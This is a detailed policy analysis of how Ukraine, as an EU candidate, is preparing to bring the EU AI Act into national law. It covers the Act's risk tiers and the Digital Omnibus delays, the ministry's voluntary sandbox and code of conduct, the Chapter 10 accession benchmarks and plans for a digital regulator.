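# Ukraine's alignment with the EU AI Act on the way to EU membership

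## What the AI Act requires and why a candidate country must adopt it

Ukraine has been a candidate for membership of the European Union (EU) since 2022. It is fighting a full-scale war against Russia and has no law on artificial intelligence (AI), but its government has committed to adopting the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). This commitment is part of being a candidate, because a country that joins the EU must accept the *acquis*, the whole body of EU law, which has included the AI Act since August 2024.

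### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Most duties fall on the *provider*, the firm or public body that develops a system (or has someone develop it) and markets it under its own name. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its work, has lighter duties. How much either must do depends mainly on the system's purpose. The European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk, and the lowest covers by far the most systems. When the Act was first proposed, an estimated 85% of AI systems would have faced no requirements.

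| Level of risk | Example | Consequence | Applies from | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Software that infers employees' emotions at work | Ban, with exceptions for medical and safety uses | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| High | Software that sifts job applicants | Strict requirements before sale or use | 2 December 2027 (2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products) | €15 million or 3% |
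| Transparency | A customer-service chatbot | Users must learn that they are dealing with a machine | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Minimal | A spam filter | None | – | – |

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prohibits emotion recognition at work and in schools, manipulation that causes significant harm, certain kinds of social scoring, predictions of criminality based solely on profiling, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. It also prohibits police from using live biometric identification in public places, except to search for victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. As a rule, a court or an independent authority must authorise each use beforehand.

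A system can count as high-risk under either Annex I or Annex III of the Act, and the two groups now have different deadlines. Annex III lists specific uses in eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists existing EU product laws. An AI system that is a product covered by one of those laws (a medical device, for example), or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if the product law requires an assessment by an outside body. A provider may conclude that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance when it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion, and this exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

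The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, test the system against metrics chosen in advance, examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep logs, provide for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. A conformity assessment must then demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. The duties are not limited to technology companies. *New EU rules on AI content transparency enter into force* (2026), a notice for Ukrainian municipalities from the portal decentralization.ua, gives the example of software that helps a local authority allocate social benefits or assess applicants for housing. Such software may count as high-risk, in which case a council in the EU would have to meet certain obligations before using it.

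Transparency duties are lighter and more visible to the public. Providers must design chatbots so that users know they are talking to an AI, and must add machine-readable marks to generated content (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations*, 2026). Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it.

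The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath most chatbots and AI agents. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, which include cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

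The European Commission and national authorities share enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems that the developers of those models build on them, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise nearly everything else. Each member state needs a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market and can order corrections, and a notifying authority, which appoints and monitors the outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments.

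The fines in the table are maximums, and for a large company the maximum is the higher of the two figures. The 7% tier applies only to prohibited practices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*), while breaches of most other obligations fall in the 3% tier (Orrick, *The EU AI Act*, 2024). Providers of general-purpose models face the same maximum of 3% or €15 million, but the European Commission imposes those fines (European Commission, *Article 101*).

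### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The EU planned from the start to apply the Act in stages. The prohibitions applied from February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models from August 2025. Most remaining provisions, and the powers to enforce them, followed on 2 August 2026. Under the original timetable, the high-risk duties would also have begun that day for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products.

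The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both deadlines for the high-risk duties less than a week before the first. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote Article 113 of the Act so that these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I, a delay of twelve. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. Most of the Act now applies, but the high-risk duties, its heaviest part, do not yet bind anyone inside or outside the EU.

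Ukraine is preparing to copy a system that existing member states have found hard to set up. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and the late establishment of authorities and conformity assessment frameworks "at national level". Member states were supposed to designate their authorities by August 2025. A year later, the European Commission was still saying that effective enforcement would depend on their doing so properly and with adequate resources.

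It is also copying a text that moves. The Omnibus did more than change dates:

- It added a ban, applicable from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.
- It softened the duty on AI literacy. Organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of it among their staff; now they must take measures to support its development.
- It narrowed the definition of a safety component, and with it the range of products that can make an AI system high-risk.
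- It took machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly and left the details to the EU's separate machinery regulation.

A Ukrainian bill that accurately translated the 2024 text would now be wrong on all of these points. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

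### The stages of accession

In accession talks, a candidate negotiates mainly over when and how it will apply EU law, with little room to negotiate whether it will. The body of EU law, called the *acquis*, is divided into 35 chapters, each covering a policy field. Ukrinform's *Ukraine receives full set of accession criteria from EU* notes that 33 of these chapters are grouped into six thematic clusters. The process begins with screening, in which the European Commission compares the candidate's legislation with EU law chapter by chapter. The candidate then submits a negotiating position that sets out how and by when it intends to align its laws and where it wants extra time. The member states reply with a common position.

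The EU then sets benchmarks, the conditions that a candidate must meet before the EU will provisionally close a chapter. The candidate and the member states open talks on a whole cluster of chapters at a formal conference, but they close each chapter separately. Ukraine received its first benchmarks before any of its clusters had formally opened. Finally, every member state and the candidate must ratify an accession treaty.

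The EU closes negotiating chapters only provisionally because it keeps checking candidates' progress. According to an EU press release on pressclub.be (2026), it monitors both alignment with the *acquis* and its implementation throughout the negotiations. The EU will therefore look for an authority with staff who apply the law, as well as the law itself. If the EU amends a law after a candidate has copied it, as happened with the AI Act in July 2026, the candidate has to adopt the changes before it joins.

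AI falls under Chapter 10, on digital transformation and media, which is part of Cluster 3, "Competitiveness and inclusive growth". The same cluster includes taxation and customs. All chapters in a cluster open together, so a candidate cannot open talks on digital law alone, however well prepared it is in that field.

### A law to copy and then replace

The EU legislates mainly through directives and regulations. A directive sets a result, and each member state writes a national law to achieve it. A candidate country that passes such a law before joining can keep it afterwards. The AI Act is a regulation, so it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" (*Article 113*). Courts and companies in Poland and Portugal work from the EU text itself, and neither country needed a national law to restate the rules on high-risk systems.

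The regulation has no such force in a non-member state, so Ukraine can only get the same rules by writing them into its own law. Lawyers use the term "approximation" for changing national law step by step until it matches EU law. On the day of accession, the regulation will apply directly in Ukraine. Most of the national copy will then be redundant, and parliament will have to repeal it or cut it down.

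National law still governs the matters that the Act leaves to each country. Member states designate the authorities and write the rules on penalties, which under the Omnibus may include warnings and other non-monetary measures as well as fines. By August 2027, each should have at least one working regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which firms can test AI systems. Each country also decides whether police may use live biometric identification at all, and a country that allows it must set out the detailed procedure in its own law. Member states may keep or introduce rules on AI at work that protect employees better than the Act does.

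Ukraine cannot copy some parts of the Act into its own law. A Ukrainian statute cannot give the European Commission the power to fine a model provider in Ukraine, nor can it enter a Ukrainian system in the EU database. Until accession, the drafters would have to give such tasks to a Ukrainian body or leave those chapters out.

Two considerations favour copying the Act into Ukrainian law at some point before membership, though they do not settle how early. If Ukraine built only the lasting parts, the authorities and penalties, and left the rest to the regulation on accession day, the authorities would have no rules to enforce and would gain no experience of enforcement, which is what the EU monitors. People in Ukraine would also have none of the Act's protection until accession, which has no date. Against this, a temporary law costs nearly as much to draft and enforce as a permanent one, and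 the Omnibus shows how quickly a copy can go out of date.

### Ukrainian firms already under the Act

The AI Act applies to many Ukrainian companies even though, as the municipal notice correctly states, it does not apply to Ukraine directly. The Ukrainian timetable matters much less for these companies. According to *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the amended text, the Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output in the EU.

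A company in Kyiv that sells recruitment software to an employer in Poland is a provider under the Act, and from December 2027 it will have to meet the same high-risk requirements as a Polish competitor. The Act also covers a company in Lviv that runs a credit-scoring model on its own servers in Ukraine and sends only the scores to a bank in Prague. If either company sold the same product only to Ukrainian customers, the Act would not apply.

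Article 2 also exempts AI systems in so far as they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which matters especially to a country at war. The word "exclusively" limits this exemption considerably. A developer of image recognition for drones who offers the same system to farmers in the EU cannot rely on the exemption for the civilian sales. Systems that exist solely for scientific research are also exempt.

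A Ukrainian AI law would therefore change little for exporters, who must follow the EU text regardless, but a great deal for firms that sell only in Ukraine, Ukrainian public bodies, and the people their systems make decisions about. The Ministry of Digital Transformation (Mintsyfra), which leads on AI policy and coordinates the accession talks on digital matters, is responsible for preparing the law. Since 2023 it has promised that a law modelled on the AI Act will follow a period of voluntary measures.

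## The ministry's plan: voluntary tools first, a law later

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation (Mintsyfra) set out its plan in two documents, neither of which has legal force. *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні* (the Roadmap) appeared in October 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* followed in June 2024 for public consultation.

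The ministry calls its plan a "bottom-up approach", meaning a move from light measures to heavy ones. For two to three years, the state offers companies voluntary tools and prepares a future regulator. Ukraine then adopts a law analogous to the AI Act, possibly in parts. The ministry had already written in the Roadmap that Ukraine would have to implement the Act sooner or later as a condition of European integration, and it never presented the voluntary stage as an alternative to binding law.

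### Why the ministry chose to wait

Oleksandr Bornyakov, then deputy minister, said in Mintsyfra's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024) that "any drastic moves regarding innovation may slow down the development of the sector." The White Paper gives a fuller argument, mostly about the limits of the state rather than the fragility of the sector.

The ministry wanted to delay a law partly because legislators lacked experience with AI. When they wrote rules for online trade or data protection, they could adapt what they knew from shops and paper files, but AI had no offline predecessor. The ministry therefore thought it unwise for Ukraine to be among the first to regulate, and adopted the rule "learn from other people's mistakes, not your own". The EU's later amendments to the AI Act partly support this view. In *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, the Kyiv lawyers Kozhukhar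 and Petrenko (2026) call the ministry's approach pragmatic and count the uncertainty over the Digital Omnibus among the reasons for it.

The ministry's stronger argument is that Ukraine lacks the capacity to enforce a law. It considers a legal ban of little use if the only remedy is a lawsuit, because an AI system can repeat the same violation many times before a court rules. Ukraine would need a regulator able to order corrections at once, which takes money and specialists. The White Paper cites the British government's plan to spend £10 million just on preparing existing regulators for AI, and concludes that Ukraine could not find a proportionate sum in wartime. It therefore considered adopting the AI Act immediately "virtually impossible". But the planned first stage is coming to an end, the war is not over, and a voluntary code does not fund a regulator, so waiting does not remove the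 obstacle.

The ministry also argues that Ukraine's AI industry focuses on foreign markets and that European partners will insist on compliance with the Act. It cites a study of 219 AI companies working in Ukraine, of which 125 (57%) had their headquarters abroad and 34 (15%) built products jointly with others or as components of others' products. It concludes that Ukraine cannot imitate Britain or Japan, which have large home markets and no accession commitments. These figures are weaker evidence than the ministry suggests, because the location of a company's headquarters does not show where it sells, and a foreign customer may be American. And while the argument supports copying the EU's rules eventually, it has no bearing on whether to delay.

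### How the three aims lead to the EU

The White Paper has three goals, which the ministry describes as equally important: competitiveness, human rights and European integration. The ministry ties all of them to the EU.

The plan is meant to help Ukrainian firms compete in the European market. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister at the time, wrote, "We give businesses time and tools to prepare for future national legislation." The ministry designed the tools around both the AI Act and the future Ukrainian law, so a firm that prepares for the law at home also prepares to export to the EU. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine develops AI regulation roadmap*, Fedorov also believed that having identical legal regimes would simplify work with European partners and attract investment.

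The ministry's main human rights concern is discrimination by AI systems that decide whether to hire someone, grant state aid or approve a loan. It accepts that protection against this requires binding rules, and it regards the EU's as among the most effective in the world. The third goal is EU accession. The ministry acknowledges that some businesses dislike the AI Act, but it sees "no moral right to stand in the way" of EU membership, which Ukrainians want, for the sake of one industry's advantage.

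The ministry admits that the first two goals conflict, because every added safeguard places an obligation on someone. When Ukraine joins the EU, it must accept the EU's balance between the two. Until there is a law, companies get free help, while the public benefits mainly indirectly, from any improvements those companies choose to make.

### What became of the tools

In June 2026 Mintsyfra listed its results as it began work on the law. The list, reported in dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*, covers four of the six main tools, leaving out system labelling and the legal advice platform.

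| Tool | Who takes part | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | Developers of AI and blockchain products, who apply for a place | Running since June 2025 |
| Code of conduct | Companies that choose to sign | Adopted in December 2024; self-regulatory body since June 2025 |
| HUDERIA assessment | Developers, with help from experts | In use in the sandbox and in workshops |
| General and sector guidance | Anyone | 11 sets of recommendations |
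| Labelling of AI systems | Developers, through an online form | Planned; no results reported |
| Legal advice platform | Companies, with law firms working for free | Planned; no results reported |

The government approved the sandbox in autumn 2024, but the ministry and its partner, the Ukrainian Startup Fund, needed until June 2025 to recruit experts and set up the application system. Companies admitted to the sandbox receive a free audit. Lawyers check the product against the AI Act and data protection rules, and can assess its effect on human rights. Technical experts examine data quality, model design, performance and security, and business analysts review the company's finances and growth plans. The company then receives recommendations, which it can ignore without penalty.

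Demand for the sandbox grew during the first year. By November 2025 it had received more than 30 applications and two companies had finished, according to Mintsyfra's *One year after the adoption of the Sandbox resolution* (2025). In December the government opened the sandbox to sole traders, cut some of the paperwork and added energy and culture to the eligible sectors (Mintsyfra, *Sandbox is becoming more accessible for developers and startups*, 2025). The June 2026 list shows 90 applications, 15 products through review and 23 experts involved. Mintsyfra's *One year of the AI and blockchain Sandbox* (2026), published the same month, reports "more than 80" applications and the same 15 companies.

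These numbers measure interest in the sandbox and how many products have gone through it. The ministry's list describes all 90 as applications to test AI products, although the sandbox also takes blockchain projects. A completed review means that experts have finished an audit, not that the product has been ruled compliant with the AI Act. The ministry says that startups have improved their products in response, but it doesn't say how many recommendations they followed. The figures also don't show how many of the 15 products could seriously affect people's rights, although under the White Paper the sandbox was meant mainly for products with a medium or high impact.

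Artellence, which analyses open-source intelligence and has built its own facial recognition system, was the first company to finish testing in the sandbox, according to Mintsyfra's *The first company successfully completed testing within the Sandbox* (2025). The legal conclusions would interest people outside the company because biometrics is one of the areas in which the AI Act is strictest, but they are confidential. "Only the startup has access to the results," Fedorov said in Scroll.media's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation and USF Launch the Sandbox Project*.

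Confidentiality makes it easier for a startup to reveal its weaknesses, but it can hinder the sandbox's second purpose, which was to teach the state how to evaluate AI products before it had to regulate them. The experts come from the private sector, though officials can learn something from meetings between participants and the bodies that oversee their sectors. The project team must also give the government a full report with legislative proposals by the end of 2026, which will be a better measure of the sandbox's success than the number of applications.

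Companies that sign the *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2024) from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation accept eight principles, among them risk management, privacy, fairness, transparency and human oversight. According to Komersant's *Ukrainian IT leaders set standards for the use of AI*, they promise to tell users that a service uses AI, train systems on varied data to avoid bias, label AI-generated content and collect feedback. Fourteen companies signed, including the writing assistant Grammarly, the software firms MacPaw and SoftServe, and the ride-hailing service Uklon.

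A largely identical group of 14 founded a self-regulatory body on 30 June 2025. Its founding memorandum, which the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine (2025) published, requires each signatory to review its own adherence regularly and report by 31 January on the previous year, including any violations it has found. The ministry has issued a template for these reports, *Звіт про етичне використання ШІ* ("Report on the ethical use of AI"). A secretariat analyses the reports and can issue a warning or demand corrections. Members can expel a company by majority vote if it repeatedly violates the rules.

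The first reports, for 2025, were due in January 2026. The ministry's figure of 14 companies, published five months later, counts only members and does not show how many reports were submitted, whether the secretariat found violations, or whether it has ever issued a warning. The reporting rules do not require companies to publish their reports, so customers cannot check for themselves.

The design has other weaknesses. Companies judge one another, with one vote each, and also decide appeals. Only a member or the secretariat can propose an expulsion, so a user harmed by a signatory's product has no formal way to start proceedings. The industry's own trade association is half of the secretariat, as IT Ukraine Association's *ITU joins the secretariat of Ukraine's first self-regulatory organisation* confirms. The other half is the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), a Ukrainian non-governmental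 organisation that helped to initiate the code. An expelled company would lose its place on a public list and some reputation, which may matter to Grammarly but would matter little to an obscure firm.

**HUDERIA** is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The ministry wanted to adapt it into a questionnaire that would rate a product's impact on human rights as low, medium or high. The rating would help decide which products entered the sandbox, and companies could also run the assessment on their own. Ukraine planned to join a pilot of the method and then adapt it to local conditions. The visible results so far are workshops and the assessments inside the sandbox. The ministry had also envisaged a form on a public website for those outside the sandbox, but the June list does not include it.

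**Guidance.** Recommendations are the simplest tool, and the ministry has produced more of them than of any other tool. The first sector guide was for the media, and later ones addressed universities and public servants. With the parliamentary ombudsman's office, the ministry also explained how data protection law applies to AI. The June 2025 guide for developers, *Рекомендації з відповідальної розробки систем із використанням технологій штучного інтелекту*, covers training data, fine-tuning, the choice of a language model, discrimination, human oversight and copyright in some technical detail. The ministry has written 11 guides, but that count doesn't show who uses them. Guidance is the tool most likely to stay useful, because companies will need explanations of the law once there is one.

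**Labelling and legal advice.** The proposed label would work like the list of ingredients on food. A developer would fill in an online form about the system's training data, algorithms and possible decisions, disclosing as much as it wished, and receive a label for its website. The label would certify only that the developer had disclosed something. Mintsyfra's *Regulation*, the ministry's current policy summary, still includes labelling in a timetable that runs to 2026. The legal advice platform was meant for companies that could not get into the sandbox. They would receive recommendations based on their impact assessment and carry them out with their own lawyers or with firms that had volunteered. Without the platform, a small company that does not get into the sandbox has little beyond the published guidance.

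The White Paper also proposed a complaints scheme for foreign platforms, in which selected Ukrainian organisations would filter users' complaints about AI and pass the justified ones to the platform for priority treatment. CEDEM and another organisation, Digital Security Lab, had agreed in principle to take part. The ministry estimated that agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google would cover about 84% of possible human rights violations. That figure is the companies' combined share of the market for generative AI models and platforms. It is a poor guide to violations, since a bank's credit-scoring model or a council's benefits software can do serious harm without involving any of the four. The scheme would have given users somewhere to complain, which the other tools do not, but it is also missing from the June 2026 list.

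### The Council of Europe's convention and action plan

Ukraine has accepted one international text on AI that is meant to bind states, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which Bornyakov signed in May 2025. The Council of Europe, best known for the European Court of Human Rights, is separate from the EU and has more member states. Its conventions are not EU law.

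The convention sets principles for the use of AI by public authorities. According to the Odessa Journal, systems must be transparent, reliable and secure, and must respect dignity, privacy and equal treatment. The convention gives governments more freedom over private companies, letting them choose voluntary measures instead of legislation. Komersant's *Security and transparency* reports that Mintsyfra has chosen voluntary measures and offers HUDERIA and its guidance to carry them out. It also notes that the convention does not cover defence.

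Ukraine has signed the convention, but parliament must ratify it before it takes effect there, and there is no sign that it has. The ministry's June 2026 list of achievements mentions only the signature. When the European Parliament approved the EU's accession in April 2026, the Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Europe Introduces Mandatory Rules for Public Authorities Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described Ukraine as a signatory.

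Ratifying the convention would not satisfy the EU, which told Ukraine and Moldova at a meeting in April 2024 that relying on it was no substitute for bringing the AI Act into national law. A state could follow every principle in the convention and still lack the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, a conformity assessment procedure or an authority that can fine companies.

The Council of Europe will also support Ukraine's work on AI through its next action plan, "Democratic Security for Ukraine", which runs from 2027 to 2030. Its Committee of Ministers adopted the plan on 18 November 2026 with an estimated budget of €70 million. AI is an official priority of such a plan for the first time, according to the headline of the Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's *Мінцифри*. However, AI is not among the four priorities listed in h.ua's *Рада Європи затвердила План дій для України на 2027–2030 роки* (2026),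 which are human rights, social inclusion, democratic institutions and independent justice. It presumably comes under one of these, with an unspecified share of the money.

### The case against starting with voluntary measures

The main objection is that the first stage places no duties on companies and gives people no remedy if they are harmed. A company can ignore the guidance, decline to sign the code and stay out of the sandbox without breaking any rule. If its recruitment software rejects applicants because of a bias in the training data, none of the six tools requires it to test the software, explain the decision or compensate anyone. Voluntary schemes also tend to miss the companies that most need oversight, because careless companies can stay out, while those with foreign customers and a brand to protect have reason to join.

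The ministry concedes much of this in the White Paper, writing that recommendations are in no way an alternative to binding law and that "we do not currently have a better tool". CEDEM, a civil society organisation on the code's secretariat, calls the self-regulatory body "great news" in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In a survey that the ministry cites, 45% of Ukrainians thought a law on AI was needed, 14% opposed one and 41% were undecided.

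The ministry replies that an early law would have protected people only on paper, because without a working regulator the state could not have found and punished all the offenders. Companies that prepare voluntarily, it argues, put better products on the market, and it expects this indirect effect to protect people much better than premature sanctions would. It also points out that existing law still applies, including the data protection law, which gives people a right to protection from automated decisions with legal consequences.

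The point about enforcement is a convincing reason not to copy the whole AI Act in 2024, but a weaker reason not to pass a shorter law. The EU itself began with the bans in Article 5, and enforcing a ban on social scoring or a duty to disclose chatbots demands far less of a regulator than checking the documentation of every high-risk system. The ministry did expect to introduce the Act in parts, but only in the second stage. The claim about indirect protection remains untested, because none of the June 2026 figures measures harm, complaints or changes in products. Existing data protection law helps some people, but a right concerning automated decisions may be of little use where an official or manager formally approves the software's recommendation.

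By June 2026 the ministry considered the preparation nearly complete and declared Ukraine "ready for clear legislative rules". A working group began drafting the law that month, according to the Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). The accompanying list of achievements included figures for applications, experts and member companies, but none for the future regulator. The lack of a regulator had been the ministry's best reason for waiting to legislate.

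## How accession talks and EU programmes push Ukraine towards a binding law

Mintsyfra had promised an AI law, and during the accession talks in 2025 and 2026 the EU made it a condition of membership. The Ukrainian government set itself a deadline of December 2028 to meet that condition.

### AI in the screening of Chapter 10

The European Commission finished its screening meetings with Ukraine in September 2025. The session on Chapter 10 covered AI among many other topics, including open data, cybersecurity, electronic identification, media and semiconductors. According to Digital State's *Ukraine's digital drive moves EU accession forward*, an article by Mintsyfra's team, the Commission described Ukraine's progress in the chapter as "well advanced".

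That judgement covers the whole chapter, and AI is one of its weakest parts. The European Commission's *Ukraine 2025 Report* (2025), its annual assessment for the year to September 2025, finds Ukrainian media law broadly in line with the main EU directive and the rules on open data partially aligned, but says Ukraine is "not yet aligned" on AI. The Commission adds that the Roadmap and the White Paper pave the way for alignment, so it accepts the ministry's route. But its paragraph on AI gives no credit for the sandbox or the code of conduct.

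Taras Kachka, the deputy prime minister for European integration, told parliament's digital transformation committee on 30 June 2026 that Ukraine already has laws in most digital fields and needs only to bring them fully into line with EU law, according to the committee's transcript. The exceptions, he said, are the EU's newest acts, on which Ukraine has no legislation.

### What the benchmarks ask for

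SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026) reports that Ukraine received the EU's conditions for all six clusters in March 2026. Kachka went through both Chapter 10 benchmarks at the June meeting.

Benchmark 10.1 requires Ukraine to have brought its national law into line with the *acquis* on electronic communications, digital services and markets, trust services such as electronic signatures, cybersecurity, data, semiconductors, AI and audiovisual media. Under benchmark 10.2, Ukraine must show that it has enough administrative capacity to enforce the laws in those fields, and its regulators must be fully independent by the time it joins.

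Benchmark 10.1 covers eight fields, and AI is one of them. As Kachka presented it, the AI condition sets no deadline and does not single out any part of the AI Act. But Ukraine cannot meet the benchmark with only seven of the eight fields, so a missing AI law could hold up a chapter in which the country otherwise does well.

The second benchmark is probably the harder one for AI. Kachka told the committee that EU requirements generally concern laws, institutions or a track record of results. Chapter 10 has benchmarks only for laws and institutions, so a new AI authority may not need to have made decisions for years before the chapter closes. It would still need the staff, money and legal powers that Ukraine lacked in 2024.

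### How closely Ukraine must follow the EU text

Several members of the committee doubted that the AI Act was worth copying. Kira Rudyk argued that many European countries now consider it excessive and that it holds the EU back in competition with the United States and China. She asked whether the Commission still insisted on the same level of regulation from Ukraine.

Kachka replied that this was more Ukraine's problem than the EU's. Ukraine's digital economy had done well partly because the state regulated it lightly, but a candidate must comply with EU rules as fully as it can. He compared accession to a game in which a player needs a certain score, preferably 100%, to reach the next level. The Commission had given no clear signal that it would accept less. He expected the EU's current deregulation to replace some rules with others, because rules are hard to give up.

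Viktoriia Podhorna had the opposite worry, that AI was changing so fast the Act would be out of date by 2028. She said Ukraine should amend its law in step with the EU and perhaps go further, for example on job losses. In reply, Kachka called the AI Act a "façade" act, one that newspapers discuss, and advised drafters to look at the EU's underlying, older commitments to fundamental rights and fair competition. He said the Act is meant to make national systems of regulation compatible, so Ukraine could have its own model as long as it worked with the EU's.

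These two answers are hard to reconcile. A law that fits the socket could differ from the AI Act in many details, while a score of 100% leaves little room for a Ukrainian model. The second answer is closer to what he recommended for Chapter 10, the digital chapter, as a whole. He preferred full compliance there without intermediate steps, because it was one of the chapters Ukraine could close fastest. In public procurement, by contrast, he said Ukraine and the Commission had deliberately left out some rules that would invite abuse if the country introduced them too early. Any freedom the drafters find will last only until accession.

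### The adaptation programme

The government approved the National Programme for the Adaptation of Ukrainian Legislation to EU Law on 1 April 2026. The programme turns the benchmarks into a list of laws with responsible bodies and dates, and provides for a separate law on AI. Benchmark 10.1 alone has 16 measures.

The AI law has a target of December 2028. That is the latest fixed date for any of the binding acts that Kachka listed.

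| Measure under Chapter 10 | Target date |
|---|---|
| Open data and reuse of public information (bill) | September 2026 |
| Faster construction of gigabit networks | End of 2026 |
| European Electronic Communications Code | End of 2027 |
| Semiconductors | End of 2027 |
| Digital services | December 2027 to January 2028 |
| Artificial intelligence | December 2028 |
| Radio spectrum | Within two years of the end of martial law |

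An official at the meeting explained that the target for AI is as late as December 2028 because the EU expects Ukraine to have both a law and an institution able to apply it. Ukraine could write and pass a law sooner, but the government had allowed time to create the institution and to recruit and train staff. Kachka added that finishing earlier would be welcome.

This planning began before the March benchmarks. Drafting formally started in May 2025, according to the Commission's 2025 report, and an interdepartmental working group gave the draft preliminary approval that December, according to the *Reform Progress Report 2025* from Ukraine's Ministry of Finance. The government also set up an information system, "Accession Pulse", to track its European commitments. The programme was nearly finished when the benchmarks arrived and gave the EU a formal standard to measure it against.

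### Cluster 3 opens

The EU opened Cluster 3 on 13 October 2026, later than the summer opening Kachka had hoped for, together with Cluster 2 on the internal market (Council of the EU, *Enlargement*, 2026). Once a cluster is open, the Commission starts to assess whether Ukraine has met the benchmarks, but what Ukraine has to do stays the same.

The Commission published its next annual report on 4 November. According to Ukrinform, it covers September 2025 to September 2026, a period that includes the benchmarks, the adaptation programme and the start of work on the AI bill. According to h.ua, the Commission recognised progress in digital transformation, among other fields, and placed Ukraine with Moldova, Montenegro and Albania among the candidates making the most progress. This is weak evidence of progress on AI, because "digital transformation" also covers telecoms, cybersecurity and public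 services, where Ukraine is much stronger.

By then Ukraine had opened four of its six clusters and closed no chapters. However good its digital laws are, it cannot close Chapter 10 until the EU confirms that it has met interim benchmarks on the judiciary, fundamental rights, justice and security. The member states must then agree to each closure. Albania needed two years to pass that stage. The Commission expects Ukraine to meet the interim benchmarks in the first half of 2027, and under a Ukrainian roadmap at least seven chapters would close that year.

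For now, a delay in the AI law does not hurt Ukraine in the talks, but that could change quickly. In Kachka's realistic scenario, Ukraine closes every chapter and signs the accession treaty in 2028, then joins in 2030. Passing the AI law in December 2028, Ukraine's current target, would leave almost no time for the Commission to assess it and for the member states to agree. To keep to this scenario, Ukraine would have to pass it well before then or persuade the EU to accept an unfinished system.

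The 2028 scenario may be too optimistic. Channel 24's *Курс на 2028-й рік* (2026) reports the Commission's view that Ukraine is reforming too slowly to finish the talks by then. If courts and anti-corruption bodies delay the whole process, the drafters of the AI law will have more time and face less pressure from Chapter 10.

### The working group and the bill

Work on the bill began in June 2026 with the first meeting of a working group of more than 100 people, including members of parliament, officials, civil society organisations, and Ukrainian and foreign AI experts. dev.ua places the meeting at the ministry (Mintsyfra), while SUD.UA places it at the parliamentary committee. In the transcript, an official tells the committee that the group operates under it and that the ministry takes part, which supports SUD.UA on who hosts the group.

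The members discussed whether Ukraine needs a law, what the bill's concept should be and how to structure it. They also heard about preparations for a regulator and about getting the industry ready. The bill was still at an early stage, though the ministry wanted to draft it within the year, and a group of that size is better suited to consultation than to writing legal text. The second edition of the ministry's dictionary of AI terms, released earlier in 2026, could help with the definitions because it combines the usage of lawyers and developers.

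The bill does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026. Until it is, nobody outside the group can tell whether Ukraine will copy the whole Act, begin with the prohibitions, or try the more independent model that Kachka described.

### Who would enforce it

The government wants a single digital regulator. Kachka said this is a Ukrainian idea and the EU does not require it. EU digital laws repeatedly call for an independent authority, and he saw no reason to create a new one for each law if the functions do not conflict.

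The plan is to build on the existing telecoms regulator, the National Commission for the State Regulation of Electronic Communications, Radio Frequency Spectrum and the Provision of Postal Services (NCEC). NCEC would first take on the EU's rules for online services. The government also considered giving it the rules for the largest digital platforms, but after consulting the European Commission it concluded that these belong with the competition authority. Officials had not decided whether the single regulator should also cover AI, but said they would consider it if the working group favoured it. They were studying the Dutch and German regulators, which cover several sectors.

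Volodymyr Ariev, an opposition member of the committee, wanted to create the regulator first and write the other laws around it. He warned that Ukraine would otherwise set up many authorities and then have to merge them, citing Parkinson's law on the growth of bureaucracy. The spring 2026 draft of the government's operational plan for AI puts the AI bill first. That bill is due to go to the Cabinet of Ministers by December 2026, and the bill on a Unified Digital Regulator is scheduled for June 2027.

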